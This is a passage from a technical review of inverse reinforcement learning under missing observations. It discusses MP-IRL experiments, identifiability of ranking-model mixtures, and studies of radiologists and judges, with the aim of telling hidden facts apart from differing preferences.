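The measure still depends on how heavily the analyst penalises perturbations. Take an episode with a single decision between two actions that the shared reward rates equally. Let g be the extra reward that the perturbation gives the recorded action relative to the other, and suppose that each unit of g adds c to the penalty. Under a softmax policy with temperature 1, the method minimises

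ln(1 + e^(−g)) + c g

The minimum is where the probability of the action not taken equals c. With c = 0.1 this gives g = ln 9, or about 2.2, and with c = 0.01 it gives g = ln 99, or about 4.6. The measured missingness is about twice as large in the second case, although the expert's behaviour and the missing fact are the same. Its size is therefore informative mainly in comparison with other measurements that use the same settings.

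The penalty also applies once per episode, not once per step. A perturbation that explains ten similar decisions incurs the same penalty as an equally large one that explains a single decision, so the method favours hidden facts that persist across decisions.

### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested MP-IRL on three navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and real intensive-care data. The accuracy figures cover all decisions in the cancer and intensive-care tests, but only the regions where paths diverge in the navigation tasks.

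| Test | What the learner observes | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy of MP-IRL | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked decisions | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
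| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simplest navigation task, an agent starts near the bottom of a square, moves up to the centre, and then heads for the left or right edge. A hidden variable with two possible values determines which edge gives a reward. The agent knows the value, but the learner sees only the agent's position. Ordinary IRL predicted 99.9% of the moves outside the central region but only 67.9% inside it. It probably did better than chance there because once an agent has stepped left, its position shows which edge it is heading for. MP-IRL raised accuracy inside the central region to 99.6%, and its perturbations appeared near the centre, where the agent's move depends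 on the hidden variable.

The other two navigation tasks add a second choice between left and right after the agent jumps to the top of the square. In the linked version, one hidden bit governs both choices, so agents go left twice or right twice. In the independent version, each choice has its own bit and all four combinations occur. The perturbation sizes were 1.2 and 1.1 for the two tasks with one bit and 2.7 for the task with two. When plotted, the fitted factors fell into two groups in the tasks with one bit and four in the task with two.

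Benac and colleagues conclude that the size of the perturbation matches the amount of hidden information. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to see why the method should produce it. The two tasks with two choices have the same layout and rewards, so an episode in which the agent goes left twice looks the same in both. The penalty treats each episode separately, so the penalty for the second left turn is no smaller when the turns also match in every other episode. If each choice needs its own perturbation, the perturbations should have been similar in size in the two tasks.

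One possible explanation is that a broad kernel covered both places and helped only when the two turns went the same way. Another is that the critic, which receives z_n as an input, learned that a push to the left at the first choice predicts a left turn at the second. Benac and colleagues warn that the critic can absorb such changes unless the Bellman and anchor errors stay small, but they do not include those errors in their results. They also used only one set of demonstrations per experiment and give no error bars.

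The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour, with a monthly decision on whether to give chemotherapy, for up to 30 months. Its full state consists of the drug concentration, three measures of tumour tissue and the month. As the researchers hid more of this state from the learner, the perturbation size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65. With only the month visible, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and MP-IRL placed its largest perturbations near those months.

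This test is stronger evidence than the navigation tasks that the size of the inferred perturbation tracks missing information, because all three versions use the same demonstrations. However, the learner doesn't see everything in any version. Even the perturbation of size 0.54 came from hiding only the weakest predictor, so the method might have inferred some of it with nothing missing.

The intensive-care data come from 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure, in the public dataset MIMIC-IV. Each hour, clinicians could give a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. The full record has 14 clinical variables and the time. With all of them, ordinary IRL matched 63.2% of the treatments, and MP-IRL matched 89.4% with a perturbation size of 5.63. With time alone, the perturbation size was 13.66. Adding some clinical variables that predict treatment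 poorly left it almost unchanged at 13.56, so it seems to depend on whether the missing variables are relevant to the decision, not just on how many are missing.

These figures allow a rough comparison like that of Altonji and colleagues. Hiding all 14 clinical variables raised the size by 8.03, and 5.63 remains with the full record. If that whole remainder reflects missing facts, those facts matter about 70% as much to the decisions as all the recorded clinical variables combined. This is possible in a ward where staff stand at the bedside, but it is a lot to attribute to information nobody has identified.

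### Mistakes and ties

MP-IRL assumes, without testing, that the expert is near-optimal. If a tired doctor chooses the wrong drug, the method looks for a perturbation that would have made the choice right. If there are two possible actions and the shared reward gives the recorded one a probability of only 5%, a perturbation in its favour lowers the total as long as c is less than 0.95. The method will therefore treat nearly any isolated surprise as a sign of missing information, and mistakes will increase the measured size just as missing facts do.

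None of the experiments varied how often the expert made mistakes. A useful test would use an expert who sees exactly what the learner sees but chooses at random one time in ten. Any perturbation the method then found would be a false positive, and its size would show how much of the 5.63 could come from error alone.

The assumption is stronger than it may appear. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, including optimality. Using these models may therefore produce systematic errors. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians decide well and the records are incomplete. But Alur and colleagues found, in a study of emergency doctors, that decisions based on a simple score can be more accurate than the doctors' own, even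 when the record lacks useful facts.

People can also choose differently because the options are about equally good. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, took this view of the same type of hospital data. It notes that clinicians often use drugs with similar, reasonably good effects without ranking them. Its method assumes the reward is known and estimates how patients respond to treatment. If clinicians gave several treatments in the same recorded state, the method requires the values of those treatments to lie within a small margin ε of one another. Any treatment that nobody gave in that state must be worse by at least ε.

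On this account, two patients with the same record can receive different treatments without any missing fact, mistake or difference in goals. Outcomes could help distinguish the two accounts. If clinicians choose arbitrarily between equally good treatments, their choice should give no information about how ill the patient is beyond what the record shows. The emergency doctors' decisions did give such information, which is why swapping them did harm. MP-IRL does not check for this and would add a perturbation in either case.

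### Two coefficients for every decision

The intensive-care model has 30 kernels and four actions, which gives 120 coefficients for each stay. The 1,684 stays contain about 100,000 recorded steps, or roughly 59 each. The model therefore fits about two coefficients for every recorded treatment decision, in addition to the two networks that all the stays share.

This flexibility is easiest to see when time is the only observation. All 30 kernels then lie along the time axis, and each can favour or discourage any of the four treatments around a particular hour. In effect, the model can fit a separate treatment schedule for each patient. With only the time, it matched 90.2% of treatments, slightly more than the 89.4% it matched with the full clinical record. Removing every clinical measurement didn't lower the match rate, so a high match rate can't be a sign that the model has captured the reasons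 for treatment.

It is also unclear how well the results would hold up on new data, because Benac and colleagues describe no division of the stays into training and test sets. They do seem to have evaluated only some of the decisions, judging by their figures. When the action a model rates most likely is not the recorded one, the recorded action has a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the negative log-likelihood. With the full record, ordinary IRL was wrong on 36.8% of treatments. Over 100,000 decisions, these errors would add at least 25,000, but the reported total is 12,407. Unless that total is on some other scale, it covers fewer than half of the decisions.

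Each stay's coefficients are fitted to the treatments given during that stay, so the 89.4% accuracy measures how well the model can describe those treatments, not how well it predicts new ones. This would be true even if the evaluated stays were separate from those used to train the networks. A fairer test would fit a patient's coefficients to the first part of the stay and predict the rest. If a lasting fact about the patient were missing from the record, the early treatments should help to predict the later ones.

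The sparsity penalty is the main protection against this kind of overfitting, and it does limit the perturbations. They total 5.63 over 120 coefficients, an average of about 0.05, and since the penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, a few larger ones probably make up most of the total. In the navigation tasks, kernels away from the branching points stayed close to zero. But the penalty only favors sparse, small perturbations, so it can't show whether a small perturbation fits a real clinical fact or a mistake.

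Benac and colleagues say that an accuracy of around 90% is to be expected in a noisy and varied clinical setting, and compare it favourably with the 50–60% of the strongest earlier methods. That range comes from their 2024 paper, and the comparison is not like for like. The best method in that paper agreed with the reference treatment in 51% of states, which were coarse categories of patients rather than individual decisions, and it could not adapt to each patient. When any treatment clinicians had used in a state was accepted, the method succeeded in every state. A better baseline for MP-IRL is the 63.2% that ordinary IRL achieved on the same record.

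### A reward for every episode

The latent factor affects behaviour through the reward, so once z_n is fixed, each episode has its own reward function. As with the driver's two trips, the fitted intensive-care model can be read either as one shared reward with hidden facts or as 1,684 slightly different rewards.

Benac and colleagues first fit the shared reward, r̄, to explain as much of the behaviour as it can without perturbations, and then hold it fixed. They penalize each perturbation they add afterwards, so the reward for an episode differs from r̄ only where r̄ fails to explain the behaviour. This is a good reason to call r̄ the common part of the reward, but it does not show that the perturbations represent facts the experts saw. A doctor who dislikes a certain drug would also need a perturbation, and the method would count the dislike as missing information.

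Benac and colleagues compare MP-IRL only with ordinary single-reward IRL, and they built the navigation tasks so that this baseline must fail. They cite several methods that infer multiple rewards but test none of them. EM clustering with two rewards would probably do well on the task with one hidden bit, because the trajectories fall into two groups, one going left and one going right. The experiments show that a latent factor for each episode improves the fit, but not that missing observations explain the data better than different goals do.

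The kernel form has a clear advantage over clustering when there are many independent hidden facts. Ten yes-or-no facts that affect ten different decisions can combine in 1,024 ways. A mixture model that treats every combination as a separate source would need 1,024 rewards and enough data to fit each one, while MP-IRL needs only about ten local adjustments per episode. But MP-IRL uses no information from other episodes to infer an episode's hidden facts, whereas a cluster pools all the trajectories assigned to it. Benac and colleagues also acknowledge that kernels are difficult to place when the recorded state has many dimensions, because covering the space takes far more data.

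A perturbation can explain an action without resembling the missing fact. In the task with one decision, the true reward is at the left or right edge, and the hidden bit determines which. MP-IRL instead adds reward for moving left or right near the centre. This predicts the same turn, but it rewards the move itself, whereas the agent only wanted to reach the edge. If a hospital's records omit a fact that affects how a patient responds to a drug, the perturbation would represent that fact as extra reward for giving the drug.

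Benac and colleagues claim only to measure the possible extent of missing observations, so they call it "potential" missingness. They do not try to recover the missing facts. Where the perturbations occur may be more useful than their total size. In the simulator, large perturbations occurred around months 3, 9 and 22. A hospital that found large perturbations at particular points in treatment could ask the staff what they were looking at when they made those decisions and start recording it.

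## Whether behaviour alone can tell the explanations apart

An analyst can read the driver's two trips, the Reacher arm's six targets and the fitted intensive-care model either as several rewards or as one reward with a missing observation. The same is true of every possible dataset if the hidden context z stays fixed within an episode, is statistically independent of the recorded starting state, and does not affect how the recorded state changes.

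### Two models with the same likelihood

Let z take the values 1 to K with probabilities ρ_z. In the several-rewards model, each value of z has its own reward r_z(x, a), where x is the recorded state. The action values then satisfy

Q_z(x, a) = r_z(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a) V_z(x′)

V_z(x′) is the value of the next state, computed from the values of the actions available there. The softmax turns Q_z into a policy π_z(a | x).

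In the shared-reward model, the demonstrator's full state is the pair (x, z) and everyone has the same reward R(x, z, a). Because z never changes and has no effect on x, the pair (x, z) can only lead to pairs (x′, z) with the same z, and it does so with the same probabilities p(x′ | x, a). Therefore

Q(x, z, a) = R(x, z, a) + γ Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a) V(x′, z)

Now set R(x, z, a) = r_z(x, a). For each value of z the two equations are identical, so they have the same solution and lead to the same policy. In both models, the probability of an episode is

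p(x_0) Σ_z ρ_z Π_t π_z(a_t | x_t) p(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)

and the likelihood of a dataset is the product over its episodes. The construction also works in reverse, since holding z fixed in any shared reward gives K separate rewards. More data can't help, because the models agree on the probability of every dataset. Nor can a criterion that penalises extra parameters, because they have equally many.

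The equivalence assumes that the analyst puts no restrictions on the rewards, but in practice methods do restrict them. MP-IRL allows local adjustments for each episode, while EM clustering gives each cluster its own feature weights. If one of these methods fitted a dataset better, this would show which restrictions suit the data, but not whether z is a taste or a fact.

Relaxing the condition on the starting state does little to tell the explanations apart. If low blood pressure is more common among older patients, a mixture with constant shares ρ_z will fit worse than one whose shares depend on age. But doctors' preferences can also vary with patients' age, for example if the doctors who favour treatment A mostly work on a geriatric ward.

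Changes during an episode are more informative. A driver who knows that a toll starts at noon may leave the highway before then. If the driver has a separate policy for each goal, and each policy is computed as though its goal will last, the driver will not prepare for the change. Leaving early therefore suggests that the driver knew a change was coming, although people can also foresee changes in what they will want.

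The economists' reading of the softmax also changes the meaning of the soft Q's bonus for random choice. In their model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the bonus is the average value of what the person saw and the analyst did not. For the 1,000 patients, with a reward gap of ln 3 and a temperature of 1, the bonus is 0.56 per decision. Compared with giving everyone B, the doctors lost an average of 0.27 per decision if the variation is error, but gained an average of 0.29 if it comes from shocks they saw.

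### Who the hidden context belongs to

A record of who made each decision can break the tie. Suppose 100 doctors each treat 100 comparable patients, and a quarter of the 10,000 treatments are A. If the doctors have fixed tastes, about 25 of them give A to every patient and the rest never do. If they all respond to an unrecorded blood pressure, each gives A to about 25 patients, with a standard deviation of

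√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

Most doctors would then give A between 16 and 34 times, and the probability that a particular doctor gives it 100 times is less than 1 in 10^60. If the records leave out the doctors' names, both explanations predict about 2,500 treatments with A and 7,500 with B.

Milder differences in taste are harder to detect. If half the doctors give A to 20% of their patients and half to 30%, the standard deviation of the counts at 100 patients per doctor is 6.6, compared with 4.3 if every doctor gave A to 25%. That difference is easy to see with 100 doctors. With only ten patients per doctor, the standard deviation rises only from 1.37 to 1.45, and sampling error could easily hide the difference. With one patient per doctor, knowing which doctor treated each patient doesn't help detect differences in taste.

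Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a general version of this test for choices between two options. Choosing B scores +1, choosing A scores −1, and m is one person's average score over repeated choices. Across people, m has mean μ and variance τ, which they call persistent disagreement. A single anonymous answer per person determines μ but not τ. For the doctors, μ is 0.5 and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.75 (1 − μ²). Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two explanations predict the same anonymous answers, any test based on those answers will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

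Two answers from the same person solve the problem, because τ is their covariance. It also follows that

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2

If doctors have fixed tastes, two different doctors disagree with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375, while the probability that a doctor departs from their own earlier choice is zero, so the gap between the two probabilities is 0.375. If unrecorded blood pressure explains the choices, both probabilities are 0.375 and the gap is zero.

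A more precise answer requires more data. The worst-case bound from Saravanan and colleagues guarantees an estimate of τ to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single answers to one question. In their simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 repeated pairs were enough to distinguish a τ of 0.35 from one of 0.02.

Noise also gives a τ of zero, so this comparison cannot distinguish noise from a missing observation. Telling them apart requires decisions about the same patient as well as decisions by the same doctor. The table shows the probability that two decisions differ, assuming that the patient's blood pressure stays the same and that nobody remembers the earlier decision.

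| Two decisions | Fixed tastes | Missing blood pressure | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, two comparable patients | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two doctors, one patient | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| One doctor, one patient seen twice | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The last row also shows how repeating a question can mislead an analyst. A doctor who sees the same patient twice sees the same blood pressure and so gives the same treatment. An analyst who compared this consistency with the disagreement between different doctors treating different patients would find a gap of 0.375 and mistake the effect of blood pressure for a difference in taste. To avoid this, the repeats have to keep the doctor the same and change the patient.

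Strictly, the identity test separates what is stable about a person from what varies, and tastes can vary. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry, and give this as a reason not to cluster data simply by person. Facts can also be stable. A doctor whose hospital has run out of drug A will give everyone B, and would look like someone who strongly prefers B. It is therefore important that the doctors' working conditions be comparable, as well as their patients.

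### What happens after the decision

Outcomes provide a different kind of evidence. If z is a fact about the world, it may change what happens next, even when the recorded state and action are the same. A pure difference in taste cannot do this, because once the treatment is given, the patient's response does not depend on why the doctor chose it.

Suppose some patients have identical records on Monday and Tuesday, except for Monday's treatment. On Monday, doctors give A to patients with low blood pressure and B to the others, but blood pressure isn't recorded. On Tuesday, everyone receives the same fluid. If 40% of the patients given A and 80% of those given B then recover, recovery differs by Monday's treatment even though the recorded state and action on Tuesday were the same. Monday's treatment can therefore be used to infer something about the patient that is missing from the record.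 If the doctors had chosen by personal preference instead, and Monday's treatment had no lasting effect beyond what the record shows, the two recovery rates would be equal.

The example requires an action that both groups receive, such as the fluid. If low-pressure patients received only A and high-pressure patients received only B, we could not compare what happened to the two groups after the same action.

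A difference in outcomes is evidence of a missing fact, but equal outcomes do not rule one out. For example, the outcome test would miss a meeting in twenty minutes, which makes being late worse but doesn't change how the car moves. The economists' model assumes that all hidden facts are like this. Rawat and Rust write its transition probabilities as g(ε′ | x′) p(x′ | x, a), so the next recorded state x′ depends on the current recorded state x and the action a, but not on the unrecorded shocks ε. Every hidden fact in that model would therefore look like a taste under the outcome test, and economists do call the shocks "preference shocks".

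A positive result can also occur when the record lacks a fact that matters but that fact did not guide the doctors' choice. For example, treatment A might have a lasting effect that the record misses, even if doctors gave it out of habit. Or the doctors who prefer A might work where the patients are sicker.

### Why three responses are not enough

The identity test works because it links several choices to one source. A ranking does this too, since someone who puts four options in order has made several choices. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when such links are enough to recover the groups in a mixture.

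Most of this work uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the softmax to rankings. Each option has a score, and the person picks a favourite from all the options with softmax probabilities based on these scores, then picks again from those that remain until none are left. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons. In a mixture, each of k groups has its own scores.

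*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which short rankings fail to distinguish two populations of annotators. In the first population, half the annotators rank four responses in the order ABCD and half rank them BADC. In the second, half rank them ABDC and half rank them BACD.

| Responses shown | Groups ABCD and BADC | Groups ABDC and BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC or BAC | ABC or BAC |
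| A, B, D | ABD or BAD | ABD or BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD or ADC | ADC or ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD or BDC | BDC or BCD |
| All four | ABCD or BADC | ABDC or BACD |

Each order in the table has a probability of one half. The two populations therefore look identical in every ranking of three responses and every pairwise comparison. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses includes both pairs. The ambiguity would disappear if the record linked each person's ranking of A, B and C to their ranking of B, C and D.

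This example works only if the groups are the same size. If 60% of people ranked the responses ABCD and 40% BADC, then 60% would prefer A to B and 60% would prefer C to D. If instead 60% ranked them ABDC and 40% BACD, then 60% would still prefer A to B but only 40% would prefer C to D, so even pairwise data would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Some parameters and almost all parameters

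Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of m options if m is at most 2k − 1. The minimum for two groups is four options.

The proof constructs a population in which each group gives one option its own score and is indifferent among the others. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of that one option, so m numbers describe each group's behaviour. If there are 2k such groups and m is less than 2k, there are more lists of numbers than entries in each list, so some weighted sum of the lists must be zero, with some weights positive and others negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures with exactly the same distribution of rankings. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights can be chosen to leave k groups on each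 side.

This result can cast doubt on a published clustering. Earlier researchers fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Four groups can't be uniquely determined from rankings of seven or fewer candidates, so Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

But the construction relies on exact ties, and a small change in the scores would usually destroy the coincidence. A model is generically identifiable if the parameters that cannot be recovered form a set of zero volume, like a line within a square. Parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution fall in such a set with probability zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that Plackett–Luce mixtures are generically identifiable when there are at least six options and

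k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With ten options the limit is 4!, or 24 groups, whereas exact counterexamples exist from six groups upwards. For any number of groups from 6 to 24, then, some populations are impossible to recover from rankings of ten options, but almost all can be recovered. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a review from January 2026, still gives *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) readers these same two bounds.

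A set of cases with zero volume can still matter in practice, because people are often indifferent among most of their options. Scores that are close but not tied may also take an enormous amount of data to separate.

Even anonymous pairwise comparisons can be enough to identify two groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five options. Only ratios of scores matter, so each group has one fewer unknown score than there are options, and the first group's share is also unknown. Four options are too few because they give six pairwise probabilities for seven unknowns, while five give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and computer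 algebra to show that, for almost all scores, the only other solution is the same two groups with their labels swapped. They also prove that choosing a favourite from sets of three is enough for two groups if there are at least four options. The ABCD example, with equal groups that never make a mistake, is one of the exceptions.

This seems to conflict with Saravanan and colleagues' proof that anonymous answers cannot reveal persistent disagreement, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues take one question at a time and assume nothing about how people's choice probabilities are related across questions. Zhang and colleagues assume that one score per option explains all of a group's comparisons, which lets them tell groups apart without knowing who gave each answer. If that assumption is wrong, identical people whose choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry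 formula could look like two groups.

### The same mixture for hidden people and hidden instructions

Myers and colleagues applied these results to robotics. They asked people to rank recorded robot trajectories and fitted a mixture of M reward functions, each a weighted sum of features. They also extended the generic result to rankings that each cover only K trajectories from a larger collection. For two rewards, the formula requires rankings of six trajectories, which is the number they used. In simulations with two experts, the single-reward model's error stayed roughly constant as rankings accumulated, while the two-reward model's error fell.

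They then ran two studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked flights of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, the participant saw an instruction either to land softly on the pad (probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (probability 0.4). The learner did not receive the instruction. In the second study, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked videos of a robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves. One shelf had other fruit but no room, one was for cooked meals, and the emptiest was for toys. For each ranking, the researchers picked one member of the pair to answer, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and did not give the learner that person's identity.

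In the lander study, the hidden context was an instruction that the participant had seen, so it was a missing observation. In the banana study, it was the participant's identity. Myers and colleagues fitted the same two-reward mixture to both and called each reward function an "expert". Without knowing the subject matter, an analyst could not tell from the fitted rewards or their shares of the mixture whether the hidden context was an instruction or a person's identity.

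Identifiability results for mixtures show when the data determine the groups' rewards and sizes, but not whether each group is a set of people or a set of circumstances.

### Adding responses that nobody ranked

MoPLEx is a method for fitting mixtures when the rankings are short. Li and colleagues first use artificial data to show that short rankings make the groups hard to recover. Each response is a list of k integers, and group c prefers responses whose c-th integer is larger. They trained a small language model with EM and checked how often it assigned rankings to the right group. With pairwise comparisons, its accuracy for three or four groups was close to random guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons. With longer rankings, it recovered the groups.

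Part of this failure is unrelated to identifiability. Even someone who knew every group's preferences could not reliably tell which group made a single comparison, because other groups would often make the same choice. If the integers are independent, the best possible accuracy with pairs is about 58% for three groups and 47% for four. These figures are well above the 33% and 25% expected from random guessing, so the method also failed to learn the groups. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers only two groups, and the experiment does not show that three are impossible to recover from pairs.

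The remedy is to generate extra responses with a language model and place them below all the responses that people ranked. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least k extra responses with distinct scores. However, the theorem applies to data in which any response, including a generated one, may appear among those ranked, whereas the procedure always puts the generated responses at the bottom. No annotator saw them, so they can't carry any information about which group an annotator belongs to. Any benefit must come from the assumption that they are worse by every group's standards. That assumption is plausible but imperfect, since in a check with trained ranking models, just over 81% of generated responses scored below the existing ones.

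The method performs well on a dataset that ranks four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. It identified the criterion for 70.9% of rankings, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. It predicted the order of pairs correctly 75.0% of the time, and 70.7% without the generated responses.

In a second dataset, of pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, MoPLEx identified the profile 57.1% of the time. Each comparison has only two possible results. If the profiles are equally common and the texts give no clue to the profile, a method can do no better than guess one profile for each result, so its accuracy cannot exceed two in 12, or 17%. Much of MoPLEx's accuracy must therefore come from the wording of the prompts and responses rather than the choices. The earlier methods scored between 18% and 20%, close to the 17% limit.

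### Several experts and environments

Recovering the groups does not resolve the usual ambiguity about each group's reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a property of the model that no choice of estimator can remove.

Differences in patience, like differences in environment, can reduce this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues show that the behaviour of two experts who share a reward can determine it up to a constant, even in a single environment, if the experts discount the future differently and the actions differ enough in their effects. A patient person and an impatient one respond differently to delayed rewards, which helps separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons identifies the discount factors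 as well as the rewards.

Rolland and colleagues' check on whether the reward is determined can give the wrong answer when the transition probabilities are estimates, because small errors can make redundant equations look independent. They give a separate condition for that case. They also show that there are fewer unknowns if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

Some additional environments are more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. The layout determines which trajectories are possible, and so which trade-offs between features a teacher can demonstrate. A reward learned in one grid works in both. In the other grid, even unlimited feedback leaves some ambiguity about the reward, so a reward learned there may fail when the layout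 changes.

None of this distinguishes several reward functions from a missing observation, because the two explanations give the behaviour equal likelihoods in every environment that meets the three conditions. Data from a second such environment can help estimate r_1 and r_2 more precisely, but can't show whether they differ because people have different preferences or because people responded to a fact missing from the record.

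A hidden context that stays fixed within an episode creates another ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues' result about states that change regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, also applies here. Adding 10 to every reward in the low-pressure episodes changes no decision, because no treatment can turn a low-pressure episode into a high-pressure one. Even if the hospital started recording blood pressure, we could not tell from treatment decisions alone whether the doctors cared more about one group of patients than the other.

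A more direct experiment would change what the demonstrators can see. Doctors could make some decisions without the blood-pressure reading or any other clue to it. If their treatments had differed because of this reading, which is missing from the record, they would stop varying with the patient's blood pressure, whereas if they had differed because of the doctors' fixed tastes, each doctor would carry on as before.

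## What studies of real decision-makers show

Comparing two doctors' decisions reveals little about the doctors if they see different kinds of patients, as they often do in ordinary records. But some hospitals and courts assign cases by queue or rota, which is close to random assignment. Over many cases, each person then sees a similar mix of the facts missing from the record, so a lasting difference between two people's decisions must come from a difference between the people.

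### Radiologists who share a queue

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the probability of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

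Researchers have usually attributed such differences to preferences, for example to some radiologists being more afraid of missing a case. If all radiologists read X-rays equally well, those who diagnose pneumonia more often should miss fewer cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that they missed more, so the radiologists can't have been equally skilled.

A made-up example shows how skill can pass for preference. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, and a radiologist forms an impression x of each X-ray. Across healthy patients x follows a bell curve centred on 0, and across patients with pneumonia it follows one centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d means greater skill. If p is the share of patients with pneumonia and a missed case is β times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to diagnose pneumonia whenever

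exp(dx − d²/2) > (1 − p)/(βp)

The left side is how many times as probable the impression is if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient does not. With p = 0.1 and β = 9, the right side is 1 and the cut-off for x is d/2.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (d = 3), β = 9 | 153 | 7 |
| Less skilled (d = 2), β = 9 | 227 | 16 |
| Skilled (d = 3), β = 33.5 | 227 | 3 |

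The first two radiologists have the same preferences, but the less skilled one is less sure of each X-ray and so diagnoses more patients to avoid missing cases. An analyst who counted only diagnoses and assumed equal skill would infer that this radiologist minds a missed case nearly four times as much as the first one does. The analyst could detect this error by also counting missed cases.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Their model assumes that radiologists differ only in skill and preferences, so it attributes any variation among equally skilled radiologists to preferences. Some of that variation may instead come from different beliefs about how common pneumonia is. In the rule above, β appears only multiplied by p/(1 − p), so a radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is will make the same decisions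 as one who is more averse to missing it.

The 39% is also a share of the differences between radiologists, which are a small part of the total variation in diagnoses. If diagnosis rates follow a bell curve, the gap between 8.9% and 12.3% implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, or a variance of about 0.0002. A yes-or-no diagnosis with a probability of about 10% has a variance of about 0.09, so knowing who read the X-ray would account for well under 1% of the variation in individual diagnoses. Most of the rest presumably comes from what the X-rays show. In a dataset that left out the X-rays, diagnoses would vary a lot within the same recorded situation, and the type of radiologist would explain hardly any of that variation.

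So this design can separate differences between radiologists from differences between their cases, and data on missed cases can then separate skill from preference. The design can't show whether one radiologist's varying decisions come from unrecorded facts or from noise. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* similarly splits the variation in how often doctors order diagnostic scans into differences in how much their patients would benefit and differences in the doctors' tendency to scan any given patient. That tendency could again be a preference, or it could reflect how well a doctor can judge without a scan.

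### What judges see, and what they do with it

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial see the person in court, but the usual dataset has just the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm limited to recorded facts could decide better than they do.

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a defendant who looks low-risk in the records may have been jailed for a good reason that only the judge could see. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges with similar caseloads. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. The outcomes for the remaining 80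 are on record because the lenient judge released them, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes for the strict judge's 80. The release rates must be equal because a judge who merely prefers to release more people will also see more of them offend. In a simulation for New York City, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. The judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, but they should have been better if the judges had departed from the predictions because of something useful they had seen. The researchers conclude that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were a signal.

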